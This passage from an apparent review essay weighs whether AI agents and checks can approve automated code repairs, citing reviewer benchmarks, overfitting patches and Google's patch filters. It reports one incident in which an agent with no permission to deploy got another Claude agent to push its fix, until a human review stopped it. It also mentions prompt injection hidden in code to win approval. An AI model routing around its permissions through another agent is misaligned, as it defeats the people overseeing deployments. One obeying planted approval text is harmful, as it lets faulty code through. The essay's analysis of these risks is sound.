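But the exceptions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If people cannot find subtle errors in generated code, their approval offers little protection against errors in the riskiest changes, although it still establishes who is responsible. Reviewers might do better with fewer changes to read, but the paper offers no evidence of this.

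### How many bugs review agents find

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft tested AI reviewers in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. Their benchmark has 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half the cases, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge. In the other half, the bug was merged, and the researchers traced it from the later fix back to the change that introduced it. They built another 800 tasks from two very large private codebases at one company.

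Each agent received the project as it stood at the time, with all later history removed, and was not told that the change contained a bug. It ranked its findings by severity. Three language models then decided by majority vote whether any of the top five findings described the known bug. The table shows the results for six of the ten models on the open-source changes.

| Model | Found, of bugs that reviewers caught | Found, of bugs that reviewers missed | Average cost per review |
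|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.24 |

The third column is the best evidence for Monperrus's position. Opus 5 found almost two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, in about ten minutes per change. Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, found little more than a third.

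Opus 5 also missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught. Its true miss rate may be higher, because the benchmark cannot include bugs that nobody has found yet. The scores don't count false alarms, which take time to investigate.

Agents did worse on large changes and on those that mixed several kinds of file. Their odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the edited lines as when it took other files, knowledge of the project or a test run to find. After the researchers adjusted for size and other differences, the agents' odds were about half as high on bug fixes as on new features. The researchers suggest that an agent reviewing a fix focuses on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it might break. The lower odds on fixes matter for automatic repair because nearly every change there is a fix.

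Detection fell by up to 25.5% on the private codebases. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the edited lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop.

The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, and they rarely ran the code. In a change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the change's description both explained what the code was meant to do. A repair tool that attaches a confident justification to a wrong patch could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way. An attacker could also deliberately deceive the reviewer through prompt injection, by hiding text in the code meant to make the agent approve it. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem.

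The researchers conclude that their evidence supports fully automated operation only for narrow changes with minor consequences. For anything more serious, they would have an accountable person make the final decision.

### Patches that pass their tests but are wrong

A repair tool normally discards patches that fail the tests, so the reviewer has to find faults in those that pass. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this on 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the original SWE-bench tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stronger tests and a later check of every label.

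Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three effort levels, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could run the code and write their own tests. The table shows how many of the 55 wrong patches each model accepted.

| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 26 | 25 | $0.120 |
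| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 | 33 | 27 | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 35 | 28 | $0.008 |

Every model did better with more effort, though Opus barely improved beyond medium. At high effort, the choice of model made little difference. Haiku accepted only three more wrong patches than Opus and cost about a fifteenth as much. False alarms were less common. Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at every effort level, and Haiku at medium effort, the worst setting, rejected 7.

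Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. The earlier reporting tool example assumed an automated reviewer that catches 80% of errors. A reviewer that caught 53%, as Opus did at medium effort, would leave 1.9 repairs in 100 wrong, barely below the tool's threshold of 2 in 100.

The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check behaviour that the original problem report did not require. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the defect and may have treated it as out of scope. Without the 32 doubtful patches, however, only 23 wrong ones remain, too few to show clearly that high effort works better than low.

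Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that uses AI to review code, and Zhang is a member of the project. Wang declares no competing interests. The project would benefit from a favorable result, but the paper concludes that no setting is a strong safeguard by itself.

A bigger concern is that Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. It also judged which tests required too much, and no person checked those judgements. The figure of 32, which would partly excuse the model's mistakes, therefore comes from the model itself. The researchers also changed 11 of the 90 labels after collecting the data, but their main conclusions hold under the original labels too.

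### Shared blind spots

Monperrus's main answer to missed faults is to have several independent agents review each change. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same faults, both miss 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, for two reviewers with the same miss rate m, the share that both miss is

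m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they jointly miss 12% of faults, three times as many as independence would suggest.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that programmers who work separately do not necessarily make independent errors. Without working together, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Individually the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

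AI reviewers also tend to miss the same errors. In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. Both accepted 21 of the same patches, compared with about 13 if their errors had been independent, a correlation of about 0.57. Haiku missed 51% of the wrong patches overall but 81% of those that Opus had missed. If Haiku reviews after Opus, the escalation rule should use 81% as Haiku's miss rate. Over-strict tests may explain some of the overlap, because both models could reasonably accept a patch that does what the problem report asked but fails the tests.

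Having the same model repeat a review may add even less. Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 reviews at high effort, and it gave the same verdict every time. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%.

### How Anthropic reviews Claude's code

Anthropic's Claude Code team already works much as Monperrus proposes. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Machines now do most of the reading in code review. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author of the change, without a rise in reverts or incidents.

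Before a change goes up for review, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent checks the edit without seeing the first agent's working context. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review covers security, and the change can't merge while either review has open findings. A classifier estimates the risk and sets the number of required human approvals at zero, one or two, but changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. After the merge, Anthropic employees use the new version first, and engineers can quickly turn off a faulty feature.

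Anthropic is more cautious with the version it sells. According to its documentation, the product's findings neither approve nor block a customer's change.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but total reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts. The figures also don't show what human reviewers would have caught, or how much of the fall in the revert rate came from better models or easier changes.

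In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, says the company's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. However, bugs that have caused incidents are probably harder to find than most.

Clinton says Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. People also check a sample of automatic approvals, and the security team tests new AI reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them. One incident shows why the company keeps human checks. An agent that investigated outages had no permission to deploy code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent to push its fix, and a human review stopped the change.

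InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team acknowledges its safeguards still lack a control. It also mentions a change that went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by a developer who blogs as paddo, says the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

The same developer's main criticism is that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. Clinton says that Anthropic's narrowly focused review agents don't share biases and blind spots, but offers no data. paddo counted 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the second review found at least one serious bug. Claude itself decided which findings to confirm, and rejected about a quarter of those it checked.

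These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about 10 changes, and one of those changes accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude reviewed it. Because paddo didn't have Claude review the same changes again, the gain may also have come partly from having a second review.

In the lights-off benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol found 57% of the bugs in a single review. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 61%, while combining reviews from three different models, two by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, raised it to 60%. Either combination cost more than three times as much as a single review. A different model may still catch faults that another keeps missing, but the benchmark gives no sign that mixing models is better overall.

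### What safety-critical code would require

In the braking function, 1 repair in 100 is wrong, and the escalation rule's threshold is 2 in 100,000. Automated reviewers would have to miss no more than 1 wrong repair in 500 for a human review to stop being worth its $60. Opus 5 missed 28% of the bugs in the open-source benchmark, 140 times that rate.

Two automated reviewers that each missed 4.5% of the wrong repairs would together meet the target of missing no more than 1 in 500 if their errors were independent. With the correlation from the Django experiment, they would both miss 2.6%, about 13 times the target rate. Supporters would therefore have to measure the combined miss rate directly instead of multiplying the separate rates. Even if the reviewers missed nothing, the test would need about 1,500 wrong repairs to show with 95% confidence that they meet the target.

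Those repairs should resemble the ones the reviewers would see in use. The lights-off benchmark covers five programming languages but not C or C++, and the Django patches are all in Python. A carmaker would need to test the reviewers on wrong repairs to its own embedded code that had passed its tests and static analyser, and to repeat the exercise whenever the model changed. According to paddo, Anthropic does something similar on a smaller scale by turning past incidents into test cases and keeping a change to its reviewer only if the score improves.

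A reviewer also needs information that the patch's author may have lacked, such as what the engine controller should do when it receives a null pointer. Two agents working from the same incomplete requirement could both accept a null check that does the wrong thing. Supporters of automated review would have to show that an automated reviewer detects when the requirement is missing and sends the repair to an engineer.

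## Whether passing tests and checkers shows that a repair is right

If tests and static analysers could show whether a repair is right, few repairs would need a reviewer. A tool could discard every patch that failed and apply the rest, and teams would escalate only changes to code without good checks. Monperrus's case for automated reviewers depends partly on tests being able to show this, because those reviewers use tests to judge repairs. Koide and colleagues' rule makes more sense if many wrong repairs pass the checks.

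The escalation rule depends on the error rate among repairs that pass the checks. Suppose a repair tool produces 100 drafts, 80 of them right, and the checks pass all 80. If the checks also pass 2 of the 20 wrong drafts, then 2 of the 82 repairs that pass are wrong, or 2.4%, just above the reporting tool's threshold of 2 in 100. To meet the braking function's threshold, the checks could let through only about 1 in 12,500 wrong drafts.

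### How a wrong patch passes

A patch is plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. It overfits the tests if it passes them but doesn't make the program behave as intended. The C function below should average an engine's recent speed readings, and its callers always supply at least one reading.

```c
int average_speed(const int *speed, int n)
{
    int sum = 0;
    int used = 0;
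    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++) {   /* should start at 0 */
        sum += speed[i];
        used++;
    }
    return sum / used;
}
```

With a single reading, the loop never runs, `used` stays at zero and the division crashes the program. A test that reproduces the crash might call the function with one reading and check only that it returns. Changing the last line is enough to pass:

```c
    return (used == 0) ? 0 : (sum / used);
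```

The crash is gone, but the function now reports a speed of 0 for an engine running at 3,000 revolutions per minute. It still ignores the first reading in longer lists, so readings of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 average to 4,000. Older tests would miss this error if all their readings were identical. A stricter test could require the right answer for a single reading, but a patch that returned `speed[0]` instead of 0 would pass it without fixing the loop.

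*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a case from SymPy, a Python mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy failed to create a point and raised an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The developers corrected the condition that detects imaginary numbers. An AI tool's patch passed the benchmark's tests, but it skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates.

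Concern about overfitting predates AI coding agents, and *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two studies from 2015. Smith and colleagues used tests that the repair tools had not seen to judge the tools' repairs to small programs. Tools that worked from stronger tests did better on the unseen ones, and novice programmers' patches overfitted too. Qi and colleagues reran patches that earlier tools had reported as successes. Some failed the tests they were supposed to pass, and others passed but broke the program. In one set-up, the patched program was a PHP interpreter that helped determine whether its own tests had passed.

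### Patches that pass on SWE-bench

SWE-bench accepts a patch after running only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu re-examined 877 accepted patches from three leading tools of the time, on 500 tasks that people had checked for quality. When they ran all of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and found differences in 260 patches (29.6%).

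A patch that behaves differently is not always wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Counting only the certain cases, they estimate that about 11% of the accepted patches were wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. The tools date from early 2025 or before, so these rates don't describe current ones.

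The tools more often added a change than left one out. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from a change that the developers had not made, and in only 4 from one that the tool had omitted. Thirteen of the 21 added special-case handling or extra safety checks, much as a repair tool might add an unnecessary null check.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, without knowing which patches were human and which were AI, and accepted only 68% of the human ones. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly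 half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did.

A rejected patch may still be correct. The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem, and a patch with poor style can still be safe. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and the models could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and the newest model in the study is more than a year old. Failing the tests was more informative than passing them. The maintainers also reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid repair for only one issue.

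*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids matters of taste by turning reviewers' demands into tests. The researchers built 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. Each task has an artificial bug, a test for that bug, and a second test for a requirement based on a real review comment. In one task, exporting an unsupported type of data must raise an error, and the extra requirement is that the error message names the type. The researchers ran each model with and without the requirement in its instructions.

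| Model | Repairs that passed the bug's test, requirement given | Share of these that broke the requirement | Share that broke it when the instructions left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 29.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 35.8% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 53.6% | 79.2% |

Altogether, 221 of the 644 repairs that passed the bug's test broke a requirement in the model's instructions. The researchers kept only tasks in which a natural fix could pass one test and fail the other, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary repairs go wrong. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and OpenAI has since released models stronger than GPT-5.5.

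The result also partly supports automation, because a machine detected every one of these violations once someone had written the test. But reviewers often first mention a requirement when they see a patch that breaks it.

### Whether the tests exercise the bug

AI agents usually run their own checks before they submit a repair, and a reviewer may see a long list of passed checks with the patch. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how much of that evidence concerned the bug. They recorded 643 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 tasks, then repeated each of its checks on the original faulty code and on the developers' fix. A check that passes on the faulty code cannot show that the fault is gone, although it may show that the patch has not broken something else.

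Of the 2,548 passing checks that the researchers could compare, 46% also passed on the faulty code. In 23.8% of the runs without extra prompting, the agent submitted a patch and all of its comparable passing checks also passed on the faulty code. On a smaller set of tasks, this happened in 40.5% of runs with a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and 18.9% with Sol.

The researchers also tried telling Sol whether each passing check had also passed on the faulty code. With this information, 13.6% of runs ended without relevant evidence, compared with 21.4% when Sol got only a general reminder. But the repairs were no better, as about 66% passed the benchmark's own tests in either case.

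Repeating the checks on the old code took a median of 11 seconds per run, so a team could require every automatic repair to come with a test that fails before the change and passes after it, adding little time. The team should not rely on such a test alone, because 27% of the checks that failed on the faulty code also failed on the developers' fix. These checks depended on details of the agent's own patch and would have rejected a correct repair written another way.

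Wu and colleagues coded 33 studies to work out what a passing test can support. They recommend recording five things about any claim that a patch is correct:

- who wrote the tests, and whether the repair tool saw them or their results
- which behaviours the tests cover
- where the expected results come from
- whether the tests ran properly, including any that the system skipped
- who judged the unclear cases, and by what rules

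Nobody has yet tested whether different people would apply the framework in the same way, or whether it saves reviewers any work. Its main distinction, between tests that guide a repair and tests held back to judge it, has experimental support. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's repairs passed a set of AI-written tests, but 50 of those failed hidden tests. After the model revised its work in response to the AI-written tests, 251 repairs passed them, but 64 of those failed the hidden ones. That is 22 more passing repairs, with 14 more wrong ones among them.

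A tool that keeps revising a patch until the tests pass, or until a static analyser gives a clean report, has more chances to pass those checks with an incorrect patch. A team can keep some of the checking independent by withholding a few tests from the tool.

Added tests can also reject good repairs. Wu and colleagues cite a project that strengthened the tests for the 500 checked SWE-bench tasks. In 53 tasks, the project team had to revise or remove new tests because they were tied to particular details of the developers' fix.

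Test records can also be wrong. Nafis (2026) looked for AI patches that exactly copied the developers' fix and so should have passed the tests (*Decided or Open?*). On the same set of bugs, an archive had recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, compared with 2.5% of another model's. A company that ranked repair tools by such records could pick the wrong one.

### Kernel repairs that only stop the crash

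Most of this evidence comes from Python projects with extensive tests. Repairs are harder to check in an operating system's kernel, the core program that manages memory and hardware. *SoK* (2026), a survey of kernel bugs, explains that a repair tool has at best one input that reproduces the crash. The rules for sharing data and memory safely are spread across millions of lines of code and rarely written down. A wrong patch can freeze the system or silently corrupt data without failing any test. Engine-control software is also low-level C code, but a carmaker should have its requirements in writing, which the kernel lacks.

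Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, tested AI agents on 534 recent Linux crashes. Claude Opus 4.5, which is about a year old, stopped 74% of them. Its patch also had the same logic as the developers' fix in only 20% of cases, according to an AI judge that had agreed with human assessments about 90% of the time. The share of valid repairs lies between the two figures, because a patch can be correct without matching the developers' version.

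Letting an agent test its patches did not close this gap. When Gemini 3 Pro could rerun the crashing input, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 58% to 75%, but the share of matching patches rose only from 15.0% to 15.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the additional successes merely suppressed the symptom. These patches typically returned early, before the line that failed, or replaced a bad value with a valid one so the program kept running. The faulty patch to the average-speed function does much the same by returning 0.

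Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, inspected 31 patches that stopped crashes. They judged 10 plausibly correct and 14 wrong by hand, while the other 7 changed the right functions but did not properly address the cause. GPT-4o wrote those patches, so the results describe an older model. In the same study, the newer GPT-5 Thinking stopped 43% of 143 crashes, but the inspection did not cover its patches.

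Kernel reviewers look for more than the absence of a crash. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) reconstructs the history of nearly 7,000 kernel bugs and finds that repairs often go through several versions, shaped by constraints that were not in the bug report.

Security repairs have a similar problem. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent patch known vulnerabilities in 101 cases from C, C++ and Java projects. A second agent then looked for another way to exploit the same weakness. It succeeded in 41% of runs, after the patch had blocked the original attack. People make the same mistake. One library's developers fixed a flaw in 2016 but left part of it open for more than nine years.

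Turning each successful attack into a new test improved the patches. The final versions blocked 84.7% of a separate set of attacks, while patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass blocked 78.1%.

### Tool-guided repair of generated C

Feedback from checkers can greatly reduce the faults they detect. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) gave small models 5,000 C programming tasks. A compiler and the static analyser CodeQL checked each program, and the model had up to three chances to repair it, with advice drawn from earlier repairs. The share of programs with security defects fell from 49% to 19% for CodeLlama 7B and from 35% to 15% for the smaller DeepSeek Coder 1.3B.

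CodeQL cannot check programs that do not compile, so those never counted as defective. Among CodeLlama's programs that compiled, the share with a defect fell from 89% to 27%, a larger improvement than among all its programs.

These models are old and far weaker than current ones, so their starting rates don't describe current models. The tasks were general exercises such as sorting, not embedded code. CodeQL both guided the repairs and counted the remaining defects, and the researchers did not report whether the programs still worked correctly. As with the AUMOVIO checkers, a lower count does not show that the code is safer.

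### What each check excludes

The table ranks six kinds of check, from weakest to strongest, by what a pass rules out. The last column applies each check to the patch that makes the average-speed function return 0. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail.

| Check | What a pass rules out | What can still be wrong | Does the faulty patch pass? |
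|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Code that the compiler cannot build | Any behaviour, including the original fault | Yes |
| Coding rules | Violations that the analyser can detect | Behaviour that breaks no rule | Yes |
| Existing tests | Damage to behaviour that the tests cover | The original fault and anything untested | Yes, if all the readings are identical |
| Reproducing test | The known failure on one input | The same fault on other inputs | Yes, if the test checks only for a crash |
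| Fuzzing | Crashes on the inputs tried | Untried inputs, and wrong results without a crash | Yes |
| Formal proof | Every violation of the stated property, under the proof's assumptions | A badly chosen property or a false assumption | Depends on the property |

The ranking is rough, because a lower check can catch a fault that a higher one misses. For example, a test suite may never run a line that breaks a coding rule, so teams need several kinds of check.

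Compiling is the weakest evidence that a repair is right, because an unrepaired function can also compile. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) gave small, older models compiler errors to work from. More of the models' patches compiled, but the patches became less similar to the human fixes. Some of the patches that newly compiled had just deleted code or put in placeholders.

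Tests written by the developer who fixed the bug are a stronger check than a single crashing input. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) explains that such tests can check whether a patch behaves as intended on nearby inputs. A test with readings of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 would expose the faulty average. But developers usually add these tests with their fix, so a tool repairing a new bug will not have them.

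Passing several kinds of checks is stronger evidence that a repair is right than passing one, but it is not proof. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that a patch can pass replayed attacks, the developers' tests and fuzzing, yet still leave the defect reachable by another path.

Unlike testing, formal proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, which makes it the most plausible technical substitute for review. But it establishes only the property that someone has stated. The faulty patch to the average-speed function would pass if that property were that the function never divides by zero, but would fail if it were that the function returns the average of all its readings.

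### What would settle the question

Nafis points out that a test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right. That takes human review or a proof that the patch is equivalent to a correct fix. For this reason, 34.7 hours of additional testing could not determine which repair method was better in one of the study's comparisons.

For some classes of repair, a tool can prove each repair right. For example, when the repair adds a U suffix to 0x80000000, the compiler comparison and a clean report from the static analyser together settle whether it is right, so nobody needs to estimate an error rate.

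Most repairs are meant to change behaviour, so a team has to measure how often the passing ones are wrong. It could have engineers compare a random sample of repairs that passed every check with their requirements, using tests that the tool was not given. If the engineers found no errors in 150 repairs, the team could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 2 in 100, which is good enough for the reporting tool. For the braking function, the team would need to find no errors in about 150,000 repairs. If the engineers miss half of the errors, both sample sizes double.

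The sample must come from the same tool, the same checks and the same kind of code, and none of the studies above provides such a sample for production code in vehicles. If the team wants a cautious estimate, it should also count undecided repairs as wrong, which would nearly triple the error rate in Wang, Pradel and Liu's study.

For the missing null check, an engineer first has to decide what the function should do when the pointer is null and write that down. A tool can then test or prove that each repair follows that decision, which may also cover many similar functions.

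## Whether a system can tell which of its repairs are wrong

Wrong repairs that pass every test would matter less if the tool could detect them, because it could then apply the repairs it scored as likely to be correct and send the rest to a reviewer. Several tools, including MISRA Copilot, already attach a confidence score to each repair. Whether such a score can support automatic repair depends on how well it ranks correct repairs above wrong ones and on whether it matches the proportion of repairs that are correct.

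### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks repairs well if wrong repairs tend to score lower than right ones. It is calibrated if the error rates it predicts match the actual ones. A score can have either property without the other.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 repairs, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If it gives every repair a 90% chance of being right, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the wrong repairs. Scores of 99.5% for the right repairs and 99% for the wrong ones would rank them perfectly but be badly calibrated, because none of the repairs scored at 99% are right.

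A percentile cut-off works with the badly calibrated scores, because the top 900 contain no wrong repairs. The escalation rule fails with these scores because all 1,000 repairs appear to be safely below the reporting tool's threshold of 2 in 100, so the team would apply 100 wrong repairs without review.

However, a team can't tell from a good ranking alone where to put the percentile cut-off. If it accepted the top 950 repairs, 50 of them would be wrong. To choose well, the team has to know how many of the repairs near the cut-off are wrong, which is a question of calibration.

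### How Google filters bugs and patches

Cambronero and colleagues describe a system designed to spare Google's developers from reading bad patches. Its repair agent can search the code, edit files and run tests, and has up to 25 steps to fix a bug. One filter runs before the agent starts, and another after it finishes.

The first filter decides whether to attempt a repair. A small model reads the bug report, but not the code, and answers "success" or "failure" to predict whether the agent will succeed. The abstention score is the probability that the model assigns to "success". If it is below 0.5, the system abstains. The researchers note that the score need not match the real success rate, as long as bugs that are easier to fix score higher.

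The prompt includes five guidelines, which four of the researchers drew up after reading 50 other bug reports. The agent is more likely to succeed if:

- the report clearly describes the wrong behaviour and the change it calls for
- the report identifies the file, function or line, or makes it easy to find
- the fix is likely to be small, simple and confined to one place
- the report gives enough context to reproduce the fault reliably
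- the report contains all the information that the repair needs

A carmaker could adapt the last guideline to the missing null check by asking whether any requirement states what the function should do with a null pointer. If none does, the tool should escalate the problem before it writes a patch.

The second filter examines each finished patch. The system builds the patched code, runs the tests that directly depend on the edited files, and discards patches that fail. If the bug came with a test that reproduces it, the system uses that test instead. It also drops any attempt in which the agent's last test run failed.

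A language model then writes a "fix specification" from the bug report and the original version of the files the agent edited, without access to the developers' fix. The specification usually contains a diagnosis and a list of properties that a correct fix should have. In a second call, the model compares the patch and its test results with the specification and returns a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score.

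The confidence score is zero if the verdict is negative. If the verdict is positive, the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its response. This measures how likely the model was to produce those words, which differs from the chance that the patch is right. The researchers acknowledge that the score is not a well-defined probability, and they use it only to rank patches and keep the top quarter or the top tenth.

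The specification made the model's verdicts much stricter. The model accepted 64% of bad patches when it judged them from a full record of the agent's work without a specification, and 28% when it had one. Keeping only the top quarter by confidence reduced this to 13%, and the top tenth to 4%.

### What the filters achieved

The researchers tested both filters on 174 bugs that people had reported at Google. The agent made 20 attempts at each bug, and a patch counted as successful if it passed a test the agent had not seen. The table gives the first-attempt success rate, which is the chance that a randomly chosen remaining patch for a bug is successful, averaged over the remaining bugs.

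| Filters in use | Bugs left | First-attempt success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% |
| Abstention and a positive verdict | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention and the top quarter by confidence | 25 | 35% |
| Abstention and the top tenth by confidence | 12 | 53% |

A developer would have to read about nine patches to find a good one without a filter, but only two with the strictest filters. The second figure is imprecise because the 53% behind it comes from only 12 bugs.

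The filters also discard a lot of good work. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, but the reported rates imply that abstention kept only about 17 of those. If the agent produced a single good patch for a bug, the strictest validation setting would let it through only 16% of the time. Google can accept these losses because a developer can still fix the bug by hand.

Abstention improved the results even though the model that validates patches also reads the bug report. The researchers suspect that seeing a patch makes this model more likely to judge that it works. In one case, the report called for removing the decimal point from numbers in a particular situation, but the agent removed it everywhere. The generated specification named the right function but left out the restriction, so the model accepted the patch with high confidence. A specification that a model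 writes from an incomplete report can have the same gap as the patch.

These results support using the filters to save reviewers' time, but they cannot justify auto-repair. Even with the strictest filters, 47% of the patches were wrong, more than 23 times the reporting tool's threshold.

The results also come from 2025 models (Gemini 2.5 Pro for repair and validation, Gemini 2.0 Flash for abstention). A current agent would probably start well above 11%, and a current model might judge patches better. But newer models still accept wrong patches. In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong patches that had passed their tests, even at its best setting.

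### Null pointers and memory errors

The researchers also tested validation without abstention on machine-reported bugs. The first set contained 198 null-pointer failures in Java programs from a live deployment. Each report included a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the failure. Reviewers judged 38% of the patches acceptable after the build and test checks. Keeping only patches with a positive validation verdict barely changed this share, but keeping the top quarter by confidence raised it to 46%, and the top tenth to 62%.

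The ranking therefore helped with a fault closely related to the missing null check. But 38% of the patches in the strictest group were unacceptable, and in the live deployment a patch was applied only if a code owner approved it.

The second set contained 50 bugs found by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for faults such as memory errors. Every bug came with a test that reproduced it. Half of the patches that passed this test were correct, and keeping the top tenth by confidence raised the share to 62%. The specification did not help here, since validation without it reached 65%. A developer who looked at four patches that had passed the test, with no further filtering, had a 74% chance of finding a correct one, and validation did not raise that chance.

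Validation made the results slightly worse for data races, which accounted for 17 of the 50 bugs. In a data race, two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time without coordination, and at least one of them changes it. Selecting the patches that passed the reproducing test multiplied the success rate by 3.1, but adding validation reduced that multiple to between 2.4 and 3.0, depending on the setting. The researchers suggest that a patch may add a lock, which makes one part of the program wait for the other. Such a patch stops the race and passes the model's validation, but a Google developer may reject it if the lock covers too much code. In an engine controller, a badly placed lock could make a task miss its deadline.

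Validation also made no meaningful difference for the 13 bugs in which a program used a value before setting it. The researchers think a good test that reproduces the bug filters out the obvious failures, so the wrong patches that remain are harder to recognise. The same difficulty would arise under an auto-repair policy, because the repairs left to judge have already passed every check.

### Whether a warning deserves a fix

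Google's abstention filter predicts whether the agent can fix a bug. A tool that handles warnings from a static analyser must also decide whether the code needs fixing. CodeCureAgent, built by Joos and colleagues, makes this decision before it edits any code.

One agent reads the rule's documentation and explores the code. It then decides whether the warning is correct, whether the developer may have broken the rule on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking the program. If it concludes that the warning deserves a fix, a second agent writes one. Otherwise, the second agent adds a comment or annotation that suppresses the warning. Either change must build, remove the warning without causing new ones, and pass the project's tests. If a check fails, the agent gets the error messages and tries again.

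This first decision can prevent harmful repairs. In one project, the analyser reported that a private field was unused, and its documentation recommended deleting it. But an external library generated other parts of the class from that field, so deleting it would have broken the program. In another, the analyser warned that a function passed two version numbers in the wrong order. The agent read the related functions and worked out that the order was deliberately reversed because the function was meant to give the opposite result.

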